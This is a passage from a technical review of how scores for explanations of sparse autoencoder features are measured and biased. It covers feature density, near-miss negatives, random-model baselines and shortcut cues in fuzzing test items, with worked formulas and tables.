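- intersection over union, the overlap between firing and matching examples as a share of all examples in either group
- AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall

Oikarinen and colleagues attribute most of the failures to how rarely the units activate. In their simulations, every metric except recall detected the extra labels on units active for more than 10% of inputs. For rarer units, the change in the failing metrics approached zero.

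Mixing in the strongest passages creates the same problem for correlation. When Oikarinen and colleagues replaced uniform sampling with a top-and-random sample, adding the extra labels lowered the score of only 60% of units. Jedryszek and Crook (2026) give an example in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, which examines features from a model that predicts protein structures. The model's inputs are chains of amino acids, which serve as tokens. Ten of the features fire on a given amino acid only in particular contexts, such as on a histidine within one short motif.

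For each feature, Jedryszek and Crook scored a rule that predicts firing on every copy of the amino acid, much like the explanation "stop". The rule's median correlation with the feature was 0.08 on random stretches of protein, but 0.47 on samples of five top-activating stretches and five random ones. The second figure is about three times the average score of GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2 neurons on such samples. The poor rule scored well because the samples contained too few places where the amino acid occurred and the feature didn't fire.

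### Metrics that fall when density falls

In the examples so far the scorer was perfect and the explanation too broad. Real scorers also make mistakes on unrelated text, and these mistakes have the opposite effect on some metrics. Let R be the scorer's recall, also called sensitivity, and S its specificity, the share of non-firing examples that it correctly rejects. When a fraction p of examples are firing ones,

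$$\text{precision} = \frac{Rp}{Rp + (1-S)(1-p)}$$

A scorer with a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 has a precision of 0.95 on a balanced test. If the feature fires on only 1% of examples, precision drops to 0.15, and at 0.01% it drops to 0.002. The scorer recognises firing and non-firing examples as well as before, but the non-firing ones outnumber the firing ones so heavily that most of its positive answers are wrong.

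Correlation also falls. If the true and predicted values are both simply on or off, the Pearson correlation is

$$r = (R + S - 1)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}}, \qquad q = Rp + (1-S)(1-p)$$

where q is the fraction of examples the scorer accepts. With a recall of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, the correlation is 0.89 when half the examples are firing ones and 0.65 when 1% are. The table extends both calculations to the mean densities of the two Gemma dictionaries, always with a recall of 0.90.

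| Density | Precision, specificity 0.95 | Precision, specificity 0.99 | Correlation, specificity 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| 0.22% (smaller Gemma dictionary) | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 0.026% (larger Gemma dictionary) | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 0.01% | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.09 |

Balanced accuracy would be the same in every row, at 0.925 for the lower specificity and 0.945 for the higher. A study could therefore find that the small dictionary scores much better if it reports correlation on ordinary text, but find no difference if it reports balanced accuracy for the same features and scorer. For half of its positive answers to be right, the scorer must accept non-firing examples no more often than the feature fires. For the larger Gemma dictionary, this means it can wrongly accept only about 1 token in 4,000.

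How a feature's firing rate changes its score depends on the type of error. If explanations are too broad by a constant factor c, then as features fire less often, balanced accuracy rises, precision stays the same, and correlation barely changes, approaching 1/√c. If the scorer makes false alarms at a constant rate, balanced accuracy stays the same as features fire less often, while precision and correlation fall. Real scores reflect both types of error in unknown proportions, so no general correction for firing rate works without examining the errors.

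Small samples also make the scores of sparse features unreliable. Cunningham and colleagues considered random passages the proper test of an explanation if the sample is large. But they expected this test to underrate their SAE features relative to the baselines, because the SAE features are sparser and fire less in each passage. In five random passages of 64 tokens, a feature with a density of 0.22% has about a 49% chance of not firing at all, if its firings are independent. At a density of 0.026%, the chance is 92%. The correlation is undefined if the feature never fires, and depends mostly on chance if it fires only once or twice.

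Very high density can also make a feature look easy to explain. Gao and colleagues scored explanations made of short token patterns and found that a dictionary of 2,048 features, with 512 active per token, did well on average. The mean density in that dictionary is therefore 25%, and they note that many of its features fire extremely often, which makes them trivial to explain. If a feature fires on 90% of tokens, the explanation "any text" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.9.

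### Near-miss negatives

One remedy for easy negatives is to choose harder ones. Paulo and colleagues say that random negatives can't be used to tell whether a feature fires on a token in general or only in a specific context, because the token is unlikely to appear in them. They propose taking negatives from passages that activate a similar feature, meaning one whose decoder direction, the vector it adds to the reconstruction, is nearly the same.

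Delisle and Tan (2026) ran such a test in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, though the paper is mainly about a different problem. They trained dictionaries on language models of several sizes and sampled 100 random features from each. The scorer had to distinguish up to 50 examples on which the feature fired from 50 random negatives, and then from up to 50 near misses on which a similar feature fired. Two open models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small 24B, each wrote explanations for the other to score.

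Every dictionary had four times as many features as the model has activations, with 64 active per token. The mean density is therefore 16 divided by the number of activations. The table lists the models from highest to lowest density, with their AUROC on random negatives and then on near misses.

| Model | Mean density | Qwen explains: random / near miss | Mistral explains: random / near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
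| GPT-2 | 2.1% | 0.753 / 0.677 | 0.714 / 0.672 |
| Pythia-160M | 2.1% | 0.723 / 0.641 | 0.704 / 0.638 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.78% | 0.773 / 0.668 | 0.734 / 0.665 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.69% | 0.832 / 0.708 | 0.786 / 0.705 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.45% | 0.833 / 0.675 | 0.777 / 0.675 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.45% | 0.789 / 0.670 | 0.764 / 0.673 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39% | 0.819 / 0.675 | 0.783 / 0.691 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.39% | 0.812 / 0.700 | 0.791 / 0.713 |

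Using near misses instead of random negatives lowers every score, and the drop is larger for models with lower density. With Qwen's explanations, the four models with the lowest density score an average of 0.075 higher than the two with the highest on random negatives, but only 0.021 higher on near misses. With Mistral's explanations, the difference shrinks from 0.070 to 0.033. This is what we would expect if easy negatives inflate the scores of rare features.

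The ranking of models also changes, but not consistently. With Qwen's explanations, Gemma 2 9B drops from first place to a tie for fourth, while GPT-2 rises from seventh to third. With Mistral's, only GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B swap places. Most of these changes could be noise, because all the near-miss scores lie within about 0.07 of each other. For their most important features, Delisle and Tan give 95% intervals of roughly ±0.04 to ±0.06 on the difference between two sets of 100.

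The table has two other possible explanations. First, density depends only on the model's width here, so any other difference between larger and smaller models could be responsible. Second, the near misses may be harder for larger dictionaries. The dictionaries range from about 3,000 to 16,000 features, and a feature in a larger one tends to have closer neighbours. If the negatives come from the dictionary being tested, each dictionary is scored against different negatives, with the hardest ones going to the largest dictionary.

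A fairer rule for choosing negatives would be the same for all dictionaries. Researchers could use passages that contain the token on which the feature usually fires, but in contexts where it does not fire. For the "can't stop" feature, the negatives would be other sentences with "stop". Jedryszek and Crook used this kind of comparison to check claims about context. They measured how much more often a feature fires in the claimed context than elsewhere, first among all amino acids and then only among those of the type named in the explanation. For a feature said to fire on glycines in loosely structured stretches, the ratio fell from 1.85 to 1.13. For a claim about prolines, the ratio fell below 1, so the claim failed.

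They also tried near misses in a task without explanations. A language model saw five stretches of protein and had to pick the one that did not belong to the feature. Guessing at random would be right 20% of the time. The model was right in 35% of ordinary trials, but in only 15% of the 150 trials where the odd one out had the same main amino acid highlighted as the others. In the ordinary trials, it had mostly recognised amino acids rather than context.

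A score on near misses, which are chosen to be difficult, doesn't measure how often an explanation will be wrong in practice. An explanation with a near-miss AUROC of 0.68 might still have excellent precision if those near misses hardly ever occur in ordinary text.

### Testing at natural rates

Another option is to test explanations on text in which the feature fires as often as it normally does. The metrics that passed both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests are meant for such data. In a further experiment, they used neurons with a known function, such as the output neurons of an image classifier, and measured how well each metric ranked correct explanations above incorrect ones. Perfect ranking would score 1 and guessing about 0. Correlation scored 0.88 on uniformly sampled inputs but 0.66 on top-and-random samples. Balanced accuracy scored 0.80 and AUROC 0.77.

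Gao and colleagues call precision extremely expensive to evaluate when GPT-4 simulates the feature. Detection is cheaper, but an explanation that matches 1 passage in 1,000 still needs about 100,000 passages to produce 100 matches. At the rate Paulo and colleagues estimated for detection with Llama 3.1 70B, checking that many passages would cost about $6 per feature, or $3,000 for 500 features. Even then, a feature that fires in 1 passage in 100,000 would probably fire only once or twice in those 100,000 passages.

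Reweighting a balanced test gives an estimate of precision from recall, specificity and density alone, but it fails for rare features because the specificity has to be known very accurately. If the scorer makes no mistakes on 100 negatives, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%. For a feature that fires in 0.1% of passages, the precision could then be anywhere between about 3% and 100%.

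It takes less work to start from the explanation. Researchers can search a corpus for passages that fit it and then check whether the feature fires on them. That check requires no scorer. They can also have a language model write fitting passages, as FADE's clarity measure does. Oikarinen and colleagues caution that tests built on generated text favour overly specific explanations, because nobody knows which other inputs would also fit the concept.

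Instead of English explanations, Gao and colleagues used sets of short token patterns with wildcards, which a program can match against text with very little compute. They measured precision and recall, and found that dictionaries with more features and fewer active ones per token were the easiest to explain this way. Easy negatives alone therefore don't account for every report that larger dictionaries do better. But token patterns can't express most abstract concepts, so English explanations might behave differently.

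Using natural rates still leaves scores hard to compare across features. F1 and correlation rank two explanations of the same feature well because the density is the same for both. Across features, both metrics fall as density falls whenever the scorer has a constant false-alarm rate, as the earlier table shows. Passing the tests of Oikarinen and colleagues therefore doesn't make a metric suitable for comparing a dictionary of common features with one of rare ones. For that comparison, researchers should publish each feature's recall, specificity and density so that readers can tell which of them changed.

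### Matching and statistical adjustment

Researchers can also leave the test alone and compare only features of similar density. Suppose that rare features average 0.80 and common ones 0.70 in both of two invented dictionaries. In the small dictionary 30% of the features are rare, and in the large one 70% are. The overall averages are

$$0.3 \times 0.80 + 0.7 \times 0.70 = 0.73 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.7 \times 0.80 + 0.3 \times 0.70 = 0.77$$

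The large dictionary appears to score 0.04 higher, although it has no advantage in either density band. Comparing the bands separately, or giving both dictionaries the same mix of densities, removes the gap.

Tian and colleagues made this kind of correction for feature sensitivity, and sensitivity still declined as dictionary size increased. Across 2,061 features from one million-feature dictionary, they also found a correlation of only −0.06 between density and sensitivity. Their test contains no negatives, so easy negatives can't affect it, and the weak correlation is therefore little evidence about detection or fuzzing. Their filters had also removed the rarest features, which would hide any effect among them.

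Matching features on firing frequency can mislead if the matched features are unusual. Jedryszek and Crook tested whether stable features, meaning those that reappear in independently trained dictionaries, are easier to interpret. They first compared the most and least stable features after matching them on firing frequency, and found no difference. The matching had put both groups in a high-frequency band where almost nothing was clearly interpretable. Among rarer features, 53% of the stable ones passed their test, compared with 6.5% of the unstable ones. They chose this rarer band after seeing where stable features did better, and they acknowledge that the figures should be read with that in mind.

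A separate analysis of 12,204 features, which used known protein annotations and no language model, showed the same dependence on firing frequency. Between the 20th and 60th percentiles of firing frequency within each layer, selecting stable features raised the share that matched a known concept by a factor of 1.72. In the top fifth it made no difference, so a single matched comparison would have shown only one of these results.

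Matching features by density is especially likely to produce unrepresentative samples when the dictionaries differ greatly in size. The mean densities of the two Gemma dictionaries differ by a factor of more than eight, so a matched sample would contain mainly the rarer features of the small dictionary and the more common features of the large one.

Regression uses all the features at once. A simple model for the score Yᵢ of feature i is

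$$Y_i = \alpha + \beta \log_{10} d_i + \gamma G_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where Gᵢ is 1 for the large dictionary and 0 for the small one, and εᵢ is the part of the score that the model leaves unexplained. The coefficient γ is the difference between the dictionaries at equal density. For the two Gemma dictionaries, whose mean densities are 0.93 apart on this scale, β would have to be about −0.03 to account for the whole fuzzing gap. In other words, a feature that fires ten times less often would have to score 0.03 higher.

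The model assumes that density has the same effect throughout its range and in both dictionaries. Under the formula for over-broad explanations, however, the effect is steep among common features and almost absent among rare ones. Where the two dictionaries' densities barely overlap, γ depends on the assumption of a uniform effect rather than on data. Density estimates are also uncertain for rare features, with a standard error of at least 26% at 15 observed firings, and they change with the corpus. A fair adjustment requires measuring density on the same text for both dictionaries and taking the test passages from a different text.

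### Rarity as a purpose of large dictionaries

A good argument against any adjustment for density is that it removes part of what a larger dictionary's extra features are for. If the number of active features per token stays fixed, a larger dictionary must have a lower mean density, and researchers build large dictionaries partly to find the rare concepts that Muhamed and colleagues describe. Holding density constant shows whether features of a given rarity have better explanations in a large dictionary than in a small one, but a researcher choosing between the two may only want to know which has better explanations overall.

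The argument is right about which question to ask, but easy negatives can still inflate a score. Rare features may score higher because they really are simpler, as a feature for a single surname would be. That is a true property of the larger dictionary and belongs in an overall comparison. They may also score higher because random passages don't expose a loose explanation, though a user who relied on "stop" would soon find that it was too loose. Adjusting for density removes both effects, whereas near-miss negatives address only the second.

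It therefore makes sense to fix the test first, then report both the overall average and the average within each density band. If a large dictionary leads overall but not within the bands, its advantage comes from having more features that fire rarely. Whether that is a benefit depends on what the researcher wants from the dictionary.

The overall average itself involves a choice, because it gives every feature equal weight. Someone who reads the explanations of the features active on a particular token will meet common features far more often than rare ones. An average that matches this use weights each score by density:

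$$\bar{Y}_{\text{use}} = \frac{\sum_i d_i Y_i}{\sum_i d_i}$$

In the invented example, if common features fire ten times as often as rare ones, the weighted averages are 0.704 for the small dictionary and 0.719 for the large one. The gap shrinks from 0.04 to 0.015 without any change to the features, the explanations or the test.

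## Scores earned by random models and by rules that ignore the explanation

Guessing scores 0.5 on detection and fuzzing, and most papers treat that as the zero point. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), about a language model designed to keep only a few neurons active at a time, reports scores of 0.500 for random guessing, 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same validation loss, and 0.866 for the new model. The paper reports a 43% relative improvement, based on the ratio of the two models' raw scores. The new model's margin over 0.5 is 3.5 times the ordinary model's. It is 7.5 times as large if the zero point is 0.565, the score of the smallest ordinary model in the comparison.

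Experiments can provide a better baseline than guessing. Some researchers run the whole pipeline on a model or dictionary with random weights. Others keep the features and test passages, and measure how well a simple rule scores without the explanation.

### Dictionaries trained on random models

Heap and colleagues trained dictionaries on five versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters:

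- the ordinary trained model
- the "step-0" model, with the random weights it had before training began
- a re-randomised model, in which Gaussian noise replaces every weight, with the same mean and variance as the trained weight matrix
- a re-randomised model that keeps the trained embeddings, the table that turns each token into its first vector
- a noise control, which is the trained model with a new random vector in place of the embedding each time a token appears

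In the three random models, a word such as "tasks" still starts from the same vector every time, so the activations contain information about which token the model is processing. The noise control removes that information. Heap and colleagues expected the control's features to score at chance.

The researchers sampled 100 features from each dictionary and used Llama 3.1 70B to explain and score them, with AUROC as the fuzzing score. In Pythia-6.9B, the curves for the trained and random models overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The pipeline therefore gives high scores to features of a random model, though not to the noise control.

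The gap in explanation scores between trained and random models narrowed as the models grew. Heap and colleagues note that earlier work had found a clear difference in one-layer transformers, which fits this trend. They also cite work on chess transformers, where dictionaries found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that language differs from chess because its concepts are already sparse: a rare word usually signals a particular concept, but a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare.

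The sample of 100 features per dictionary limits what the overlap shows, because a gap of 0.03 at a single layer could easily go unnoticed in a sample that small.

The amount of training data per feature also differs between models. Every dictionary in the main experiment was trained on 100 million tokens, with 32 features active on each token. The smallest model's dictionaries have 32,768 features, which fired about 98,000 times each on average during training. The largest model's dictionaries have 262,144 features, which fired about 12,000 times each on average. If complex features need more data to learn, the largest trained model's dictionaries may have missed many of them, which would narrow the gap. Heap and colleagues found similar results with a billion tokens on the 70M and 410M models, but did not report this check for the 6.9B model.

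### Why random models have explainable features

A random network can preserve the structure of its input. Suppose the input vector x is a mixture of a few active features z, combined by a matrix D, plus some noise ε. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

The output is a mixture of the same features z, pointing in the directions WD. A dictionary trained on the output can still find these features, even if W is random. Real networks also have nonlinear steps. In toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, these steps did not destroy the sparse structure and sometimes made the data look sparser. The experiments don't show whether random transformers mainly preserve sparsity or create it.

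In the paper's examples from random versions of Pythia-6.9B, one feature fires on "trainers", another on "papers" and another on "small". A fourth fires on "Stark", in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company. The explainer missed this pattern and described the feature as firing on nouns for people or things that have authority over something. Random models have many features that are easy to explain in principle, but the explainer can still get them wrong.

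Heap and colleagues found that a measure of token variety does separate trained from random models. For each feature they took the passages where it fires most strongly and added up its activation on each distinct token. If p_v is the share of the total that falls on token v, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

Entropy measures how widely a feature's activation is spread across tokens. With a base-2 logarithm, a feature that fires only on "tasks" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that divides its activation equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, average entropy rose with depth, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not rise with depth. The noise control had high entropy throughout because its features fired on unrelated tokens.

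High entropy alone therefore doesn't show that a feature is meaningful, but entropy is more informative when combined with the explanation score. In the random versions of Pythia-6.9B, features that fired on a wider variety of tokens had lower fuzzing scores. The trained model had some features with both high entropy and high scores. They respond to many different words, and the explanation still captures what those words have in common. Averaging over all features hides this group, so reporting the average score within bands of entropy would probably show more of the difference between trained and random models. A feature that fires on one token only in a particular context would still count as simple, however.

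### Random directions in a trained model

A dictionary can also be partly random while the language model is a normal trained one. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained such dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They compared ordinary dictionaries with three versions that restrict either the encoder, the part of an SAE that determines when each feature fires, or the decoder, which holds the features' directions:

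- Frozen decoder: the directions stay at their random starting values while the encoder trains.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value must stay at 0.8 or above.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder weights stay random, and only the firing thresholds and the decoder train.

To score explanations, the researchers sampled 200 features from each dictionary at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. GPT-4o mini wrote each explanation from up to 15 strongly activating passages, then judged 50 passages where the feature fired and 50 random passages where it did not. The abstract reports scores of 0.87 for the baselines and 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries. In the body of the paper, the BatchTopK dictionary with a soft-frozen decoder scores 0.88, against 0.90 for the ordinary BatchTopK dictionary.

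The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that none of its 73,728 starting directions is likely to lie within a cosine of 0.8 of any given target. But a direction that starts at r can move to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where u is any direction at right angles to r. The feature can therefore reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target of its choice, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. This leaves a lot of room for learning.

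Both decoder baselines let the encoder train freely. Detection, fuzzing and simulation all test when a feature fires, which the encoder determines, so a dictionary with random decoder directions can still have learned meaningful firing patterns. The frozen encoder is therefore the more relevant baseline for explanation scores. Its features did much worse, with only about 30% scoring above 0.7.

This result is closer to what Paulo and colleagues found with an untrained dictionary. They gave the encoder 131,072 random directions, used the same directions in the decoder, and kept the 50 most active features on each token. The median score was 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 for the trained dictionary of the same size on Gemma 2 9B. When they instead gave the scorer random explanations, the median was 0.51 on both tasks, so the firing patterns of the random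 directions were only slightly explainable.

The table compares these nulls.

| Null | Language model | Encoder | Decoder | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heap and colleagues, random models | random | trained | trained | overlaps with the trained model in Pythia-6.9B |
| Heap and colleagues, noise control | trained, random input | trained | trained | near chance |
| Korznikov and colleagues, soft-frozen decoder | trained | trained | close to random | 0.88, against 0.90 |
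| Korznikov and colleagues, frozen encoder | trained | random, with trained thresholds | trained | about 30% of features above 0.7 |
| Paulo and colleagues, random dictionary | trained | random | random | 0.55, against 0.76 |

Scores were high when the encoder was trained and the activations had some consistent relation to the text, even if the language model was untrained. The random dictionary's low score shows that an arbitrary direction is hard to explain. This is consistent with the high scores on random models, because training a dictionary can find explainable directions in them.

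The sizes of the gaps are harder to compare, because the studies used different models, scorers and passages. The explanation scores of Korznikov and colleagues also come from a single training run. If scores vary by about 0.1 from feature to feature, the difference between two averages over 200 features each has a standard error of 0.01, so the gap of 0.02, which is small in any case, may be due to chance.

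It is still unclear why partly random dictionaries can do so well. Korznikov and colleagues noticed that reconstruction had almost stopped improving after 5% of training, when most decoder directions were still close to where they started. They suggest that the encoder learns to choose useful combinations of directions from a large random set. They also tested dictionaries on synthetic data with 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. The recovered features were mostly the most frequent ones. A dictionary can therefore reconstruct data well while missing most of the real features, at least when the data is this simple.

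### Counting marks instead of reading explanations

A score can also be high because the test items reveal the correct answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, by Xupeng Chen, checks for this with rules that use only properties of how each test item was built, such as the number of marked tokens. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* found that pipeline settings affect scores more than SAE architecture does, but such a comparison would not reveal a flaw common to every setting.

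The main test uses fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia for 500 random features of a GPT-2 dictionary. Each run has 20 windows where the feature fires and 5 where it doesn't. All the windows have some marked tokens, but the code chooses the marks differently for the two groups:

1. In a firing window, it marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the window's maximum.
2. It counts all active tokens in the firing windows, including weakly active ones, and takes the average per window, rounded up. Call this n.
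3. In each non-firing window, it marks n tokens.

In an invented example, a feature has activations of 10, 4, 1 and 0.5 on four tokens of a window. The code marks the first two, which are above the threshold of 3. If the other firing windows are similar, n is 4, so every non-firing window has four marks. Anyone who knows this can answer "no" to windows with four marks and "yes" to the rest, without knowing what the feature represents.

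On the real data, firing windows had 1.9 marks on average and non-firing windows had 3.6. The counting rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that originally scored these features averaged 0.838. The rule classifies every non-firing window correctly because they all have n marks. It misclassifies only the firing windows that also have exactly n marks, which at this accuracy are about 6% of firing windows.

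The rule has an unfair advantage because it uses n, which the code computes from the feature's activations and scorers aren't given. Chen also tried rules that don't need n. One finds the largest number of marks in the run and answers "yes" to any window with fewer. In a test on 500 new features, with the rule and the analysis fixed in advance, it scored 0.902, compared with 0.844 for the stored scorers. On a small set of Gemma 2 2B runs, counting with n again beat the stored scorers, by 0.981 to 0.794. The rule without n scored 0.837, but its lead over the stored scorers could be chance, because there were only 27 runs from 12 features.

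Neuronpedia stores the scorers' answers but not the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. The evidence for the reconstruction is good, because a published version of the scoring code produced the same marks for every item and reproduced the stored order of the items in all 2,030 runs. Nobody outside Neuronpedia can confirm that the site used exactly that version.

A general bound shows how much marks alone can reveal. If P₊ and P₋ are the distributions of mark patterns in firing and non-firing windows, then any rule based only on the marks satisfies

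$$\text{balanced accuracy} \le \frac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)\bigr)$$

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of patterns under the two distributions. If 70% of firing windows have one mark and 30% have two, while every non-firing window has two, TV is 0.7 and the best rule based on the number of marks scores 0.85. If the two distributions are identical, no such rule can score above 0.5.

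### Centred windows and sorted passages

A rule can also score well using only token positions. Neuronpedia's GPT-2 examples are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, so the peak fell on the ninth token in 91.3% of firing windows. In fuzzing, the rule "yes if the ninth token has a mark" scored 0.979. Part of this score comes from the code's fixed random seed, which causes the same positions to be marked in all of a feature's non-firing windows. With truly random positions, the rule would score 0.880, still above the stored scorers' average, but it would beat them on only about half of the runs.

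Centring has a similar effect on simulation. The simplest rule predicts 1 for the middle token and 0 everywhere else. If a feature fires only on middle tokens, the correlation is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{1-\pi}{1-\pi+\kappa^2}}$$

where π is the fraction of tokens that are in the middle, here 1/17, and κ is the standard deviation of the activations on the middle tokens divided by their mean. With 20 equally strong peaks and 5 windows without any activity, κ is 0.5 and the correlation is 0.89. Real features also fire on other tokens, and the average for the 500 GPT-2 features was 0.732. By comparison, a Llama 3.1 8B simulator that had the explanations scored 0.386 on about 50 features of the same dictionary, where the middle-token rule scored 0.720.

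In the top-and-random test on OpenAI's neuron data, a scorer can also gain by recognising which passages are active, even if it can't tell which tokens are. Chen calculated that perfectly predicting each passage's average activation, with no information about individual tokens, would score 0.288 on 400 neurons, while GPT-4's simulations averaged 0.160. An explanation that names the right topic may legitimately help a scorer recognise active passages. But the released files also list the five strongest passages first, and a rule that predicts 1 for those and 0 for the others scored 0.227. GPT-4 did not see that order, so the rule's score is a warning about the data, not evidence that GPT-4 exploited the order.

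A correlation can be divided into the part earned within passages and the part earned between them:

$$r = r_w\sqrt{(1-\eta^2)(1-\hat\eta^2)} + r_b\,\eta\,\hat\eta$$

Here r_w is the correlation between true and predicted activations after subtracting each passage's average, and r_b is the correlation between the passages' true and predicted averages. η² is the share of the true activations' variance that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. The first term is zero for an explanation that identifies the right passages but not where the feature activates within them.

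Other tools have only some of these cues. SAEBench also centres its windows, but it uses detection, where the scorer sees no marks. The current version of the pipeline by Paulo and colleagues no longer centres windows by default, but in Chen's reconstruction it always marks the same position in non-firing windows. A rule based on that position alone scored 0.978.

### Whether scorers use these cues

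A language model doesn't necessarily follow a rule that outscores it. Chen tested this by removing the cue, giving each non-firing window the marks of a firing window of the same length and keeping the text, explanation and order the same. The counting and middle-token rules fell to about 0.5, as the bound requires. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, had scored 0.861 on the old items in a new local run. On the new items its score changed by only −0.001 (95% interval −0.005 to 0.003), so its score did not come from the marks.

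Google had retired the other main scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, so Chen replaced it with Gemma 3 27B. Gemma's score rose by 0.028 without the cue, mainly because it rejected more of the non-firing windows. If the cue had inflated the score, the score would have fallen without it. However, a quarter of Gemma's responses were unusable, so the comparison covers only 386 of the 500 features.

The stored answers contain one sign that Gemini used a mark on the middle token as a cue. It accepted firing windows 24 percentage points less often when that token had no mark. For Llama the difference was 4 points, which could be chance. If windows with an unusual peak were just harder to judge, Llama should have had more trouble with them as well. Neither scorer was less likely to accept a firing window when it had the same number of marks as the non-firing ones.

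The cues could distort the ranking of dictionaries if they are stronger in one than in another. On windows rebuilt from the two Gemma 2 9B dictionaries, the counting rule scored 0.953 for the 16,000-feature dictionary and 0.925 for the 131,000-feature one. The larger dictionary had the higher published score, so a scorer that relied on the count would have understated its lead. When Llama scored both dictionaries with and without the cue, the gap between them changed by 0.004 (interval −0.007 to 0.015), which is small compared with the published gap of 0.03.

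This test doesn't confirm the published ranking either. In the new run, the larger dictionary scored 0.025 lower with the original marks and 0.021 lower with the matched ones, and both intervals include zero. This shows that the marks did not affect Llama's comparison of these two dictionaries, but the test covers only one scorer and one pair of dictionaries.

Chen also checked the ranking of individual features, using simulation scores from Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The scores on Neuronpedia's centred windows had a rank correlation of 0.73 with scores on longer windows cut at random positions, and 0.51 with the scores of the middle-token rule. By a criterion fixed in advance, these correlations did not show that centring had distorted the ranking. But nobody knows whether the test would detect such a distortion, because the cue Chen planted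 in real data raised the scores without changing the ranking much.

Jev's average score was 0.478 on the centred windows and 0.331 on the others. In a further experiment that varied centring and length separately, shortening the windows from 64 to 17 tokens raised the score by 0.084, while centring them lowered it by 0.006. Features are active on a larger share of the tokens in a short window, which would raise the correlation if the scorer's false-alarm rate is constant. Simulation scores from windows of different lengths are therefore not comparable, regardless of any effect the cues have.

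A scorer trained on such data may behave differently from a general language model. Chen trained a small network to predict which tokens fire in Neuronpedia's windows. It scored 0.526 when trained with the explanations and 0.438 when trained without them. On the longer random windows, the version trained with explanations scored only 0.193. A small scorer trained on stored examples will probably learn at least partly from how the examples were cut.

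### Checks for a fair test

Chen proposes counting a score as evidence about an explanation only if

$$\text{score}(e) > S \quad\text{and}\quad \text{score}(\tilde e) \le S$$

where e is the real explanation, ẽ is an explanation taken from another feature, and S is the best score of any rule on a list fixed in advance. These rules can use the positions and marks but not the text or the explanation. On the longer random windows, Jev scored 0.331 with real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, while the rules that predict fixed positions were near zero. The Llama 8B simulator scored 0.194 and 0.019. Both were clearly using the explanations.

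Whether a scorer meets the criterion depends on the test as much as on the scorer. Llama 70B scores 0.861 on the original fuzzing items and fails the first condition, because the middle-token rule scores 0.979. Once the marks match, Llama scores almost the same but passes, because the best rule then scores about 0.5. A reader can then rule out the marks as the source of Llama's answers.

A shuffled explanation is a useful check, but it can miss a scorer's reliance on the number of marks. If the explanation is about cooking and the marked words are about tax, a scorer may answer "no" every time and get 0.5. The same scorer might still use the number of marks to decide borderline cases when the explanation is correct. The experiment with matched marks therefore adds evidence beyond the 0.51 that Paulo and colleagues found for random explanations.

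Chen recommends that benchmarks do four things:

- report the best rule that ignores the explanation beside every score
- cut windows at random positions, and include the special token that marks the beginning of the text when computing activations
- choose the marks in non-firing windows from the same distribution as in firing ones
- report the within-passage part of simulation scores

The beginning token matters because GPT-2 produces extremely large activations at the first position, and without the token an ordinary word takes that position. The recomputed feature activations had a median correlation of 0.98 with Neuronpedia's when Chen included the token and 0.08 without it.

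### What a baseline-corrected score is

The simplest correction subtracts the score of a null from the score of the real dictionary:

$$C = Y - B$$

The corrected score is Y − B, where Y is the average explanation score and B is the average score for the null with the same explainer, scorer and test. For the larger Gemma 2 9B dictionary, the corrected fuzzing score is 0.76 − 0.51 = 0.25 with random explanations as the null, and 0.76 − 0.55 = 0.21 with random directions. For the Gemma 2 2B dictionary of Korznikov and colleagues, the corrected score is 0.02 with the soft-frozen decoder as the null.

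The right null depends on the claim. A researcher can compare explanations with shuffled ones to show that they carry information about their features. To show that training the dictionary found better features than random directions, the researcher should compare it with a random or frozen encoder. Showing that the features reflect what the language model learned requires a dictionary trained on a randomised version of that model. Passing one of these comparisons is little evidence of passing the others. For example, features from the random Pythia models easily beat the noise control, although the models had learned nothing.

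Subtraction makes less sense for rules such as counting marks. For Llama 70B, it would give 0.861 − 0.979 = −0.118, even though the model's score stayed the same after the cue was removed. It is better to fix the test until the rule scores 0.5.

Some researchers may prefer to express the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible, (Y − B)/(1 − B). This gives 0.47 for Gemma 2 9B with random directions as the null, and 0.17 for the soft-frozen comparison. The division accounts for how little a score can improve on a high baseline, but it also magnifies errors. If B is 0.88, an error of 0.01 in Y changes the result by 0.08.

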